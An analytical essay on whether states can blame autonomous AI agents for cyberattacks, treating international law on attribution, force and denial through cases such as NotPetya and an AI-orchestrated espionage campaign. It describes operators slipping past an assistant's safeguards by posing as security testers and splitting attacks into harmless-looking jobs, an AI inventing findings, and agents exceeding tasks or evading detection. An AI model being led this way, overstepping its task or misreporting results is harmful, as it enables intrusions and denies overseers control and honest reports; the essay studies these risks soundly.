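In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are tired and frightened and misread what is in front of them. Courts usually convict no one when soldiers kill civilians through an honest mistake, so if that is an accountability gap, armies have always had one. A government could use this argument to ask for the same leniency for an AI's mistakes that human mistakes already get.

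Marta Bo, who works on the same body of law, has replied to Heller. She objects to treating humans and machines as two separate sides, since people decide to build and use the machines. In her 2021 article on the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians, she considers whether knowingly running a risk counts as intending the result.

The sources of law differ on the mental state required. Under Article 30 of the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, holding that recklessness could be enough.

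For an invited accident, the choice between these standards decides the case. Suppose state A's commander had read the British institute's test results and then removed the rule that a person must approve each intrusion. He would know that the agent had perhaps a one-in-twelve chance of doing something unauthorised, but not that it *will* attack a hospital in the ordinary course of events, so on a strict reading of Article 30 he would not be liable. Under a recklessness standard he might be convicted, if there was an armed conflict and the attack met the other elements of the crime. Heller's comparison with a soldier who makes an honest mistake doesn't help him much, because that soldier did nothing beforehand to make the mistake more likely.

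Before anyone asks about the commander's state of mind, there has to be something he did. Paola Gaeta raised this problem in the title of a 2023 article, *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* A soldier who fires a rifle has attacked whoever he aimed at. It is less clear whether a soldier who switches on a weapon that selects a target the next day has attacked that target or only released something that did. The comparison with landmines favours the view that he has attacked it, because a soldier who lays a mine doesn't choose who steps on it, yet nobody calls the explosion the mine's own act.

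The law of war also places duties on individuals. Pacholska (2022) points out in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that these duties bind those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon can't pass them on to it. This applies less clearly to the hospital case because, if the ministry is telling the truth, the agent's task was to map networks and nobody in the unit planned an attack. An accident claim about a spying tool that turned destructive is therefore harder to answer than one about a weapon that hit the wrong target.

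### The school in Minab

In February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Commentators blamed AI, on the theory that software had picked the target. American officials could have used that as an excuse, but they told reporters that human error was the cause.

One explanation is that the claim of human error was true. Another is that blaming human error was less damaging than blaming an AI. Both claims deny that anyone chose to hit a school, so a state can use either to seek a milder response. But a claim of human error doesn't require a military to admit that it has lost control of its systems. In state A's calculation, it offers much the same R for a lower C. Its drawback is that superiors or journalists may want to know who made the error, while an accident claim shields that person from blame.

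The case is weak evidence about what a government would do after crossing a red line. Remarks to reporters are not a formal account by a state, and the accident claim would have fitted poorly because the theory was that AI had chosen the target for a strike that people then carried out. But the case does suggest that blaming the machine isn't every government's first instinct, and that this excuse will appeal most where human error is hard to believe. A mistyped coordinate can explain one missile, but not an agent that spent hours working its way into a hospital's servers.

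### When an act belongs to the state

States answer for wrongful acts under the law of state responsibility. Its main text is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution here means legally treating conduct as the act of a state, so investigators can establish who did something without settling whether it counts as an act of the state.

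Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do in their official capacity is an act of the state, and the armed forces are an organ. Article 7 applies this even when organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for officers who had shot a French national, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after he failed to give them money, although no Mexican government had wanted the killing. Likewise, if a member of state A's cyber unit had attacked the hospital against orders, state A could not use the lack of an order as a defence.

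An AI agent is not a member of the unit. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that the Commission wrote its articles entirely about human beings, acting alone or in groups. She thinks there has to be some human conduct to attribute, and that some lawyers overlook this when they call attribution simple because everything the armed forces do counts as the state's conduct, with or without AI. As the operator's control shrinks, she would look for that human conduct further up the chain of command.

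When an operator uses image recognition as an aid and can see the target himself, the relevant conduct is his own act. An air-defence battery in automatic mode leaves him only seconds to intervene, so his power to override it means little, and the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the battery and the limits set for it. Systems that recommend targets for a person to approve fall in between. If the operator can't really evaluate the recommendations, Boutin again relies on the conduct of whoever decided to adopt the system. In the hospital case, that would be the officers who gave the agent its task and access, and they are organs of state A.

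Boutin describes state responsibility as objective, meaning that nobody has to prove an official's state of mind unless the particular rule requires it. Pacholska agrees, and locates the wrongful conduct in the commander's choice to use the weapon at all. They disagree about causation. Boutin argues that the human conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach, while Pacholska holds that responsibility depends only on the rules of attribution. This disagreement hardly matters for the hospital, because the agent would not have been in the network if the unit hadn't sent it. It would matter more if an agent had copied itself to other machines and attacked something a year after the unit thought it had shut the agent down.

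In a 2016 article on artificial superintelligence, J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel argued that states can't be responsible for fully autonomous machines over which they have no direct and effective control. Boutin partly agrees. She writes that if future systems evolve beyond human control, the link to human conduct could be "too vague and weak" to support attribution.

Boutin and Pacholska both consider treating the system itself as an agent of the state in the legal sense, someone through whom the state acts. Article 7 could then cover an AI that breaks its instructions just as it covers a soldier who does so. Boutin is wary because this suggests that machines have a legal personality. Pacholska is more willing. She starts from the International Court of Justice's 1949 definition of an agent as any person through whom an organisation acts, and sees nothing in it that would exclude an object.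 She is concerned about fairness to the commander, who might have fielded a properly reviewed weapon in conditions like those of its tests. It seems wrong that he should face military justice so that the victims can have a claim against his state. She presents this as a proposal, and no court has adopted it.

The dissent has little force for the agents of 2026, since people chose to start them and gave them their tools. It would also give the least careful state the best defence, because losing control of a system would end a state's responsibility. Governments that expect to be victims as well as users are unlikely to accept that. In 2019 the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed that accountability can't be transferred to machines. Their expert group added in 2022 that a state is responsible for any wrongful act involving such weapons.

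### Pleading force majeure

State A could admit that the act was its own and argue that circumstances excused it. Article 23 excuses a breach that is due to force majeure, an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. The usual example is a military aircraft that a storm drives into foreign airspace. (China made this plea for the balloon that crossed the United States in 2023.) The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk of it.

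Pacholska observes that lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure but treat a failure of design differently, because a state has a duty to review new weapons before using them. An agent getting around its limits looks more like a failure of design, because it is pursuing its goal in the way its training led it to and the people who set the limits got them wrong.

The exclusions weaken state A's plea, because it chose to put the agent into a foreign network and, after the disclosures of 2026, can hardly call such behaviour unforeseen. Each new incident makes it easier for other governments to believe that an agent acted by itself, but harder for a lawyer to argue that nobody foresaw it.

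State A has a stronger case if an outside attacker hijacked the agent. The victim could still ask whether the unit had protected the agent properly, and weak security might count as state A's own contribution to the event. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether state A must compensate the victim for material loss.

### What the broken rule requires

Even when conduct is attributable to a state, Boutin notes, the state doesn't incur responsibility for damage it causes without violating international law. A red line is not automatically law. Two governments can announce that they will not use AI against hospitals without binding themselves legally. If state A had exceeded a politically agreed limit on the autonomy of its cyber agents, and no treaty or other rule covered the matter, the accident claim would matter only for trust and retaliation.

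Existing law applies to an attack on a hospital, but only some of the relevant rules require intent for a breach, so the effect of claiming an accident depends on the rule.

The principle of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians in armed conflict. Pacholska tests it with an imaginary base protected by an automatic gun. Villagers flee towards the base at night, carrying machetes to defend themselves against the fighters chasing them, and the system identifies them as a threat. They ignore the warning lights and sounds. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. In the other, the system fires on its own, without a separate check.

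She considers it defensible to say that the commander who checked did not violate the principle, provided that no other precaution was feasible, because his mistake was honest and reasonable. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission reasoned similarly in 2005. It accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. Some scholars disagree, pointing out that the treaty text of the rule does not mention intent, while the list of grave breaches, which are crimes, explicitly requires it.

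If the majority of this practice is right, an accident claim can remove the breach as well as soften the response, but only if the commander checked the target. Pacholska finds a clear violation when the gun fires unchecked, because the people in charge had not done everything practicable to verify the target. State A would have to show what precautions it took, and if a unit let its agent act without approval, its case would look more like that of the unchecked gun.

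Anyone who writes a new red line will face the same problem. If states promise not to *direct* attacks at hospitals, an accident is arguably no violation, but if they promise to *ensure* that no system under their control disables a hospital, a state that claims its system did so by accident is admitting a violation. Negotiators may care more about this choice of verb than about any definition of AI.

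### Force without intent

In peacetime, the most serious charge would be a breach of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force against other states. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines cases where an AI system takes forcible action its operators did not intend. Physical harm to people or property can qualify as force, and a growing number of states would include cyber operations that cause comparable harm by disabling networks. Buchan adds that the effects must be sufficiently serious. Cancelled surgeries and diverted ambulances might meet that test.

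Most commentators believe that a breach requires intent, but they can mean different things by it:

- Specific intent: the state meant to use force against a particular target and hit it.
- Hostile intent: the state meant to use force against that country, even if it hit the wrong target there. Buchan finds that most of the few writers who have looked closely at intent favour this version.
- General intent: the state meant to use force against someone, and it doesn't matter where the effects landed.

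If state A really sent its agent only to map networks, it had none of these kinds of intent. Buchan illustrates the hostile-intent view with a surveillance operation that unexpectedly wipes data or disables systems, which on that view is not a breach. If the unit had instead sent the agent to disable the victim's air-defence radar and it disabled the hospital, state A would have had hostile and general intent but not specific intent. The invited accident is again the hard case. Hostile intent can cover effects that were virtually certain to follow, but a commander who only makes an attack on a hospital more likely does not meet that standard.

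Buchan rejects the majority view and holds that responsibility under Article 2(4) is objective. His main historical case is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The pilots had an outdated map. Other scholars emphasize that China didn't accuse the United States of violating the ban on force. Buchan notes that in the Security Council debate, China called the incident a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the Charter.

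That is suggestive, but as he concedes, none of them cited the prohibition itself. They may have thought that the Americans were negligent, or that meaning to bomb someone was enough. Iran's case over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 points towards negligence. Iran told the International Court of Justice that even a mistaken identification would have been so grossly negligent that nobody could call it excusable.

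Buchan's better evidence comes from the views many governments have recently published on how international law applies to cyber operations. He finds none that makes intent or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the 2012 American statement lists intent as one factor among several. A position paper's silence on intent is weak evidence that the law doesn't require it, since the government may not have had accidents in mind, but the Australian wording is hard to reconcile with such a requirement.

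He also argues on practical grounds that requiring intent would leave gaps in responsibility whenever an AI system malfunctions, and would make the victim prove what a government was thinking, which is seldom possible. Under an objective rule, a state gains no legal advantage by falsely claiming an accident.

Buchan uses causation to limit state responsibility. The state's conduct must have been necessary for the harm, and closely enough linked to it to justify holding the state responsible. Tribunals have expressed the second requirement as directness, proximity or reasonable foreseeability. State A easily meets the first, because the harm would not have happened without its agent. Foreseeability is harder to establish, and depends on whether a reasonable state in A's position would have expected an agent with those tools and limits to disable systems it was supposed to map. The unit's tests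 and safeguards are therefore relevant even on the strictest reading, because State A might escape responsibility by showing that nobody could have expected harm, though not by saying that it meant none.

The agent may have been a defensive system that mistook harmless traffic for an attack and struck back. Lawyers have written little about mistaken self-defence, but Marko Milanovic tentatively suggests that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse an on-the-spot defensive reaction. Another reading of the Charter allows self-defence only if an attack really occurred, which makes a mistaken state liable however careful it was. A machine has no honest beliefs, so if reasonableness is the test, it makes sense to apply it to the people who trained, tested and released the system. A government that had never tested its system against deception, or against other automated systems,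 would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable.

### What the excuse still buys

State A will therefore often be responsible whether or not anyone believes its claim that the AI acted on its own. It must then stop the wrongful act, offer guarantees against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation for the injury, whether the act was an accident or a decision. An apology doesn't fulfill these duties if the ministry keeps running the same agent under the same limits.

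State A also worries about countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that the victim may take in response to a wrongful act. Under Article 51 of the Commission's articles, these must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act. The Commission's commentary on the most serious breaches lists intent to violate the rule among the factors that make a breach serious. If state A's claim of an accident is believed, it should therefore reduce what the victim may lawfully do in return.

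The claim that an AI acted on its own could have a larger effect on the right of self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice rejected the American plea of self-defence for attacking Iranian installations after a missile and a mine had damaged ships. One of its reasons was the lack of proof that the missile and the mines had been aimed specifically at the United States. Force in self-defence must also be necessary, which is hard to argue if the agent has been shut down and nobody meant to send it. A government that persuades others that the act was an accident may have to pay compensation, but it has gone some way towards making a military response unlawful. This is the legal counterpart of the difference between P and R in the earlier calculation.

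State A could also use the claim to defend itself against the lesser charge of unlawful intervention. International law forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs by coercion, and many writers think coercion has to be intentional. State A could argue that an agent that entered a hospital's network on its own was not meant to make the victim's government do anything. If the damage falls short of force and the intervention charge fails, the victim can complain only that state A violated its sovereignty, and some governments, notably the British, have doubted that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

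### When a company runs the agent

A different rule applies if the agent belongs to a private company, as in the Medicare case, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States. Under Article 8, a private actor's conduct becomes the state's if the actor was following the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contra rebels. Washington had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the court required proof that Washington had effective control of the particular operations in which they broke the law.

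Nothing reported about the Medicare break-in suggests that American officials knew about it, let alone directed it. On the public facts, then, the break-in was not an act of the United States, and the US government does not need to claim it was an accident. If the American military had bought the same model and used it against Australia, Article 4 would have applied regardless of who built the model.

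A state still has duties about what happens on its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. The court held Albania liable because it must have known of the mines and gave no warning, and didn't need to find that Albania had laid them. Under the broader standard of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent harm but need not prevent every harm.

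The word "knowingly" matters here because the United States could not have knowingly allowed a break-in that OpenAI itself had not yet noticed. The next such case would be different, because Washington now knows that agents run by American companies have intruded on foreign government systems. If it took no reasonable steps and an agent then disabled a hospital abroad, the victim would have an argument against the United States, though what counts as a reasonable step is unsettled. Boutin suggests testing, monitoring and certification of private systems. She bases this mainly on human rights duties, which a state owes to people within its own jurisdiction, so those duties would help Australians less than Americans.

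A government that wanted deniability could try to exploit this. It could leave a friendly company's agents loosely supervised, hint at which networks interest it, and give no instructions that would satisfy Article 8. Afterwards it would be accused of poor supervision instead of an attack. This is a version of the invited accident in which the state is responsible for less, because the conduct itself is not attributable to it. The plan is risky because the government must rely on hints and on a company that keeps its own records and may publish them.

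The company can be sued, and at least one legislature has limited how it can defend itself. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm from claiming that the AI did so autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

The law bars companies from arguing that the machine acted alone, but it doesn't make them liable for everything their systems do. The parties can still dispute what people knew and did, which is close to Buchan's position on the use of force. The law is also no use against state A, because foreign governments are generally immune from such suits in American courts. No equally clear international rule stops a government from saying that the machine acted alone. States could adopt one, and it would place little burden on careful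 governments, since they could still point to their precautions.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, the obvious forum for such a rule, but have not yet agreed on one. At the convention's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, though the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said one remained possible.

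More than 100 states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying reports by The Guardian and the Associated Press, says that Russia dragged out the talks to resist tighter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. Two of the states best able to field such weapons are therefore under no new obligation.

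The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Under such a treaty, a government that said its weapon had done something nobody could have predicted would be admitting that it had used a prohibited weapon. Its best defence would be to insist that the weapon was predictable, which would make an accident harder to believe. The hospital case might still fall outside the treaty, because the talks concern lethal weapons that select and attack targets, and state A would say that its agent was only software for mapping networks.

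## How do states deny cyberattacks, and what does AI change?

Governments were attacking each other's networks and denying it long before software could choose its own next step. Most of them denied the act itself, whereas state A admits the act but denies choosing it. Their record is still relevant to state A's claim because it shows how long a false denial tends to last and why governments keep making denials that hardly anyone believes.

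### Proxies, false flags and fake crime

The simplest way for a state to deny a cyberattack is to let someone else carry it out. In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, and floods of junk traffic then knocked out the websites of its government, banks and newspapers. Investigators traced the attacks to groups in Russia that were not part of the state. Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski write in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that the Russian authorities refused to cooperate or hand anyone over, which effectively gave the attackers immunity. In 2009 an activist in Nashi, a Kremlin-backed youth movement, said he and some friends had taken part. No order from the Russian government has come to light, and there may never have been one.

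Tim Maurer, in *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), sorts governments' relations with such proxies by how much control the government has. It can hire a group and direct its work, give money or tools to people who share its aims, or look away while a group attacks its rivals. The Estonian case fits the last description. A government that only looks away leaves little evidence for investigators, but it also has little control over what the proxy attacks. Officials who knowingly make an AI accident more likely face much the same tradeoff, because they leave little evidence of their intent but have little control over what the AI does.

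The law also makes proxies attractive to states. Writing about Russia's cyber proxies, Chatham House (2026) notes that few rules of international law address non-state actors directly, so some observers place proxies in a "normative safe zone". Under the test from the Nicaragua case, a government can arm and train a group without becoming responsible for each of its attacks.

Alternatively, a state's own hackers can pose as another state or group, or invent one. In 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole emails and financial records from Sony Pictures and demanded that it withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement. Sony cancelled the release, then showed the film online and in a few hundred cinemas, so Poznansky and Perkoski count the threat as a partial success. State A's excuse doesn't suit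 such threats, since a malfunctioning agent would have no demands to make of the victim.

Finally, a state can disguise sabotage as ordinary crime. Ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, suits this well because criminals use it so often that victims don't at first suspect a government. It also does its damage whether or not the attackers intend to provide the key.

### NotPetya

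On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine restarted and displayed a demand for 300 dollars in bitcoin. The program, which researchers named NotPetya after an older ransomware program, had arrived in an update to M.E.Doc, Ukrainian accounting software that many companies used to file taxes. It then spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a leaked American hacking tool. It stopped work at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others, and the White House estimated the damage at about 10 billion dollars.

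NotPetya passed for criminal ransomware for a day or two. Each victim's screen showed an identification code, which in working ransomware lets the criminals find the right key. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that NotPetya's codes were random, so the attackers could not have unlocked the files even for victims who paid. The attackers also gave a single email address for all payments, and the provider closed it on the first day. Victims paid roughly 10,000 dollars in total.

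That showed that the attackers wanted to cause damage, but it didn't identify them. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that the code and methods resembled those of a group that had already attacked Ukrainian banks and that ESET linked to earlier attacks on the country's power grid. It also found that the hackers had hidden a back door in M.E.Doc's updates as early as April. The back door collected each company's official registration number, so the hackers could tell whose network they had entered. About three quarters of the infections that ESET detected were in Ukraine, and the attack came on the eve of the country's Constitution Day.

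Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack within days. According to the Washington Post, the CIA concluded in November 2017, with high confidence, that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had created NotPetya. Britain and the United States said so publicly on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the United States imposed sanctions the following month. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six named GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia has denied responsibility throughout.

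Russia could also have claimed that NotPetya spread further than anyone intended, but it never did, and the claim would have required admitting that it had attacked Ukraine. The worm chose its next machines automatically, and it is still unclear how much of the damage outside Ukraine the GRU wanted. It even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Russia's accusers avoided the question of intent. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which held Russia responsible for the damage to Maersk without requiring proof that a Russian officer had wanted to harm a Danish company.

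### The opening ceremony in Pyeongchang

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in South Korea, a cyberattack disabled the Games' website and app and the stadium's Wi-Fi, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Technicians had most systems running again by the next morning. The program responsible, Olympic Destroyer, wiped data and asked for no ransom.

The attackers had filled the malware with clues that pointed to other hackers. Parts of the wiping code resembled tools of the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. Other parts resembled tools that analysts associated with China, and the way it stole passwords and spread resembled NotPetya. Within days, security companies had grounds to suspect three different countries.

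Kaspersky's researchers exposed the most elaborate false clue. Microsoft's tools for building Windows programs usually leave a small hidden record of the versions used. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus program, but it listed much older tools than those that had built the rest of the file. Someone had copied it in by hand, and there is no innocent reason to do that.

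Discovering the forgery cleared North Korea but did not identify the culprit. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, examined malicious documents that hackers had sent to organisations connected with the Games. He traced the servers the documents contacted to a web domain that had also been used in the 2016 break-ins at American state election boards. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged GRU officers over those break-ins. The choice of target also pointed to Russia. The International Olympic Committee had barred Russia's team from competing under its own flag because of doping, while North Korea was sending athletes to march alongside the South's.

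Russia's foreign ministry denied involvement two days before the ceremony, predicting that Western media would blame Russia for attacks against the Games. Just over two weeks after the ceremony, unnamed American officials told the Washington Post that the GRU was responsible for the attack and had tried to make it look North Korean. Britain and the United States did not officially blame the GRU until October 2020.

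In both cases the intelligence services seem to have known who was responsible well before their governments spoke, so politics explains the months of silence better than forensics does. *The Problem with Proxies*, in The Cipher Brief, calls it "incredibly difficult" to connect a proxy's attack definitively to the government that commissioned it. Florian Egloff is less pessimistic. He argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that attribution is still tedious, but that states have become better at it and investigators have identified who was behind much of the significant activity.

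The forged record also hurt the GRU. If the GRU had left no clues at all, investigators could still have suspected a clumsy criminal or a test gone wrong, but the copied record proved that someone had planned a deception. A government that plants evidence of a malfunction runs the same risk.

### Denials that nobody believes

Governments still deny cyberattacks even though investigators often find the culprit. The intelligence historians Cormac and Aldrich offer an explanation in *Grey is the new black* (2018). Many famous covert operations were never plausibly deniable, although writers on the subject usually assume that they have to be. American newspapers reported the training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. President Nasser of Egypt knew so well who was behind Britain's secret war against his interests in Yemen that he sent the organisers a Christmas card. Cormac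 and Aldrich call such operations implausibly deniable, because everyone can see who is responsible but the government still doesn't acknowledge it.

In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, at best nobody would suspect Britain, and at worst nobody could prove its part. In a deniable operation, there might be arguable evidence against Britain, but ministers still considered it politically feasible to deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. By the second standard, a denial can be usable even if it convinces nobody. A claim that an operation was an accident could also meet that standard, as Russia's might in Leys's imagined crisis over the Turkish jet.

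Other governments may go along with a denial because they don't want a fight either. Cormac and Aldrich, drawing on the political scientist Austin Carson, describe a "tacit collusion" during the Cold War, in which each side knew what the other was doing but kept up the pretence of secrecy, since admitting the truth would have brought pressure to escalate. They see the same logic in Syria in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces and the lack of acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis. Washington publicly accused Moscow over NotPetya that same month, so going along with one denial doesn't stop a government from challenging another.

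Poznansky and Perkoski add that an attacker may reveal itself privately to the victim. The victim can then say publicly that it doesn't know who was responsible, and give in to some demand without its own citizens calling for retaliation. Outsiders can't tell whether the victim's ignorance is real. The same problem would affect accident claims. If the victim announces that it accepts state A's explanation, other governments learn very little from this about what happened in state A's cyber unit.

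Pretending to believe an attack was an accident is also easier than pretending not to know who did it. A security company can contradict a government that claims ignorance by publishing a report on the servers. If the government instead says it has no reason to doubt state A's account, network traffic can't refute that statement. Exposing the pretense would take a leaked order or an intercepted conversation, which are rarer than malware samples.

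Governments can keep up a false denial only if the public tolerates it, which is less certain when the target is a hospital than when it is a few soldiers in Syria. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* used three surveys to test how Americans react to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, and found that using proxies softened the reaction only modestly. Respondents judged who was to blame, not whether the harm was intentional, so claiming an accident might soften the reaction more. Still, the result suggests that governments can most easily go along with each other's denials when their citizens hardly notice the events.

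Denial also has a domestic use. Cormac and Aldrich note that some scholars see deniability mainly as protection for senior officials, who can say they knew nothing and punish "rogue elephants", meaning subordinates who supposedly acted on their own. A human subordinate may object, produce a memo or write a book. Blaming an AI agent avoids this problem unless the people who operated it dispute the story.

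### When a proxy goes too far

Suppose state A had paid a criminal gang to map the victim's networks, and the gang had disabled the hospital. The foreign ministry could make almost the same statement, that it asked for a map and nobody authorised the rest. In both cases the government set a goal and left someone or something else to choose the steps. An AI agent resembles a proxy in this respect, but the two differ in several ways.

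A gang may have shut down the hospital for its own reasons, such as a ransom, a grudge or a mistaken belief that its patron would be pleased. Investigators can test those explanations by looking for a payment or an argument between members. An AI agent has no bank account and no grudge against the hospital. If it went beyond its task, the cause must lie in its training, its instructions, its tools or outside interference. State A chose at least the instructions and the tools, so an investigation into the cause would reach state A much sooner than it would with a gang.

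People can also be arrested and questioned. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* describes how the US Justice Department charged three people in January 2024 over a plot, developed by Iran's intelligence ministry, to murder an Iranian dissident. Such defendants can describe who hired them and what they were told, and they have reason to do so if it shortens their sentences. An AI agent's record of its instructions may be more detailed than any confession, but it is stored on state A's computers.

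A government that sincerely blames an AI agent for an attack has a harder time showing good faith than one that blames criminal hackers. In January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at Washington's request. Whatever Moscow's reasons, a government that hands over or prosecutes useful hackers loses something, and other states can see the loss. Shutting down an AI agent is a much weaker gesture because the government can keep a copy. To show good faith, it would have to give up something it can't restore so easily, such as the secrecy of its logs.

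A state's claim that its AI agent exceeded its task is harder to disprove than the same claim about a gang, but it helps the state less in court if a military unit ran the agent.

A gang that has gone too far usually has some reason to stop, since its members fear prison or their patron. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University worry that software has no such restraint. A rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, they note, while a cyber agent could copy itself and carry on. They also expect states to field such agents before testing them fully. A small country without nuclear weapons might want an automatic system that retaliates if an enemy destroys its government, and such a system would target electricity, fuel and water. Dubber and Lazar found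 no public evidence in 2025 that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. If they are right about the incentives, genuine accidents will become more common.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides the best public evidence of how much a state's hackers already leave to AI. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

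The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software then divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the break-in. In another, it spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.

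People chose every target. They also decided when to move from scouting to attacking, when to use stolen credentials to get deeper into the network, and what data to keep. They had to check the AI's work because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it could see only what its own model was doing. According to Fortune (2025), it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report doesn't give the evidence. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* quotes the security analyst Michal Wozniak, who thought the episode was exaggerated and called it advanced automation. His objection is about how intelligent the system was, but a denial depends on who chose what. Anthropic's account of those choices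 is specific and would damage the group's sponsor.

If that sponsor had admitted the intrusions and blamed the AI, the records would have shown a person entering each target and approving each attack. The excuse would be much more believable for something that happened between two approvals. If Claude had been told to copy a database and had also wiped the server, an operator who spent ten minutes on the campaign might have been as surprised as the victim. A government that wanted to be able to claim an accident would therefore require fewer approvals, and could justify that by saying it saves time.

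AI also reduces the number of people who know about an operation. Work that once needed a team might need one or two operators, so fewer people could defect or boast. But GTG-1002 rented its model from an American company, which had records of the conversations and published its account within two months. A state that ran its own model on its own machines would avoid giving an outside company those records.

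Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and finds the same way of working among criminals, activists and spies. The company says an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Justin Key Canfil's *Honing Cyber Attribution* (2016) had already warned that this indicator overlooks states that outsource their attacks to less capable groups.

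One case in the new report shows how AI could weaken a more useful kind of evidence, similarities in code. A Russian-speaking operator's agents checked whether security products were detecting the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they weren't. Analysts who link attacks by comparing code, as ESET did with NotPetya, will find less to compare if the code keeps changing. Anthropic still connected the campaign to Russian espionage because its targets included Ukrainian officials, European diplomats and makers of drone parts, and its methods fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. In the hospital case, though, such evidence helps only with the question of who attacked, which state A has already answered.

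### Agents that imitate known hackers

Forging the North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer took skill. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could imitate a state's hackers when simply told to. They chose the Russian espionage groups Fancy Bear and Cozy Bear, the GRU's Sandworm unit (which was behind NotPetya and the Olympics attack), the Chinese group APT41, and Lazarus. They wrote instructions for imitating each group from its public entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques.

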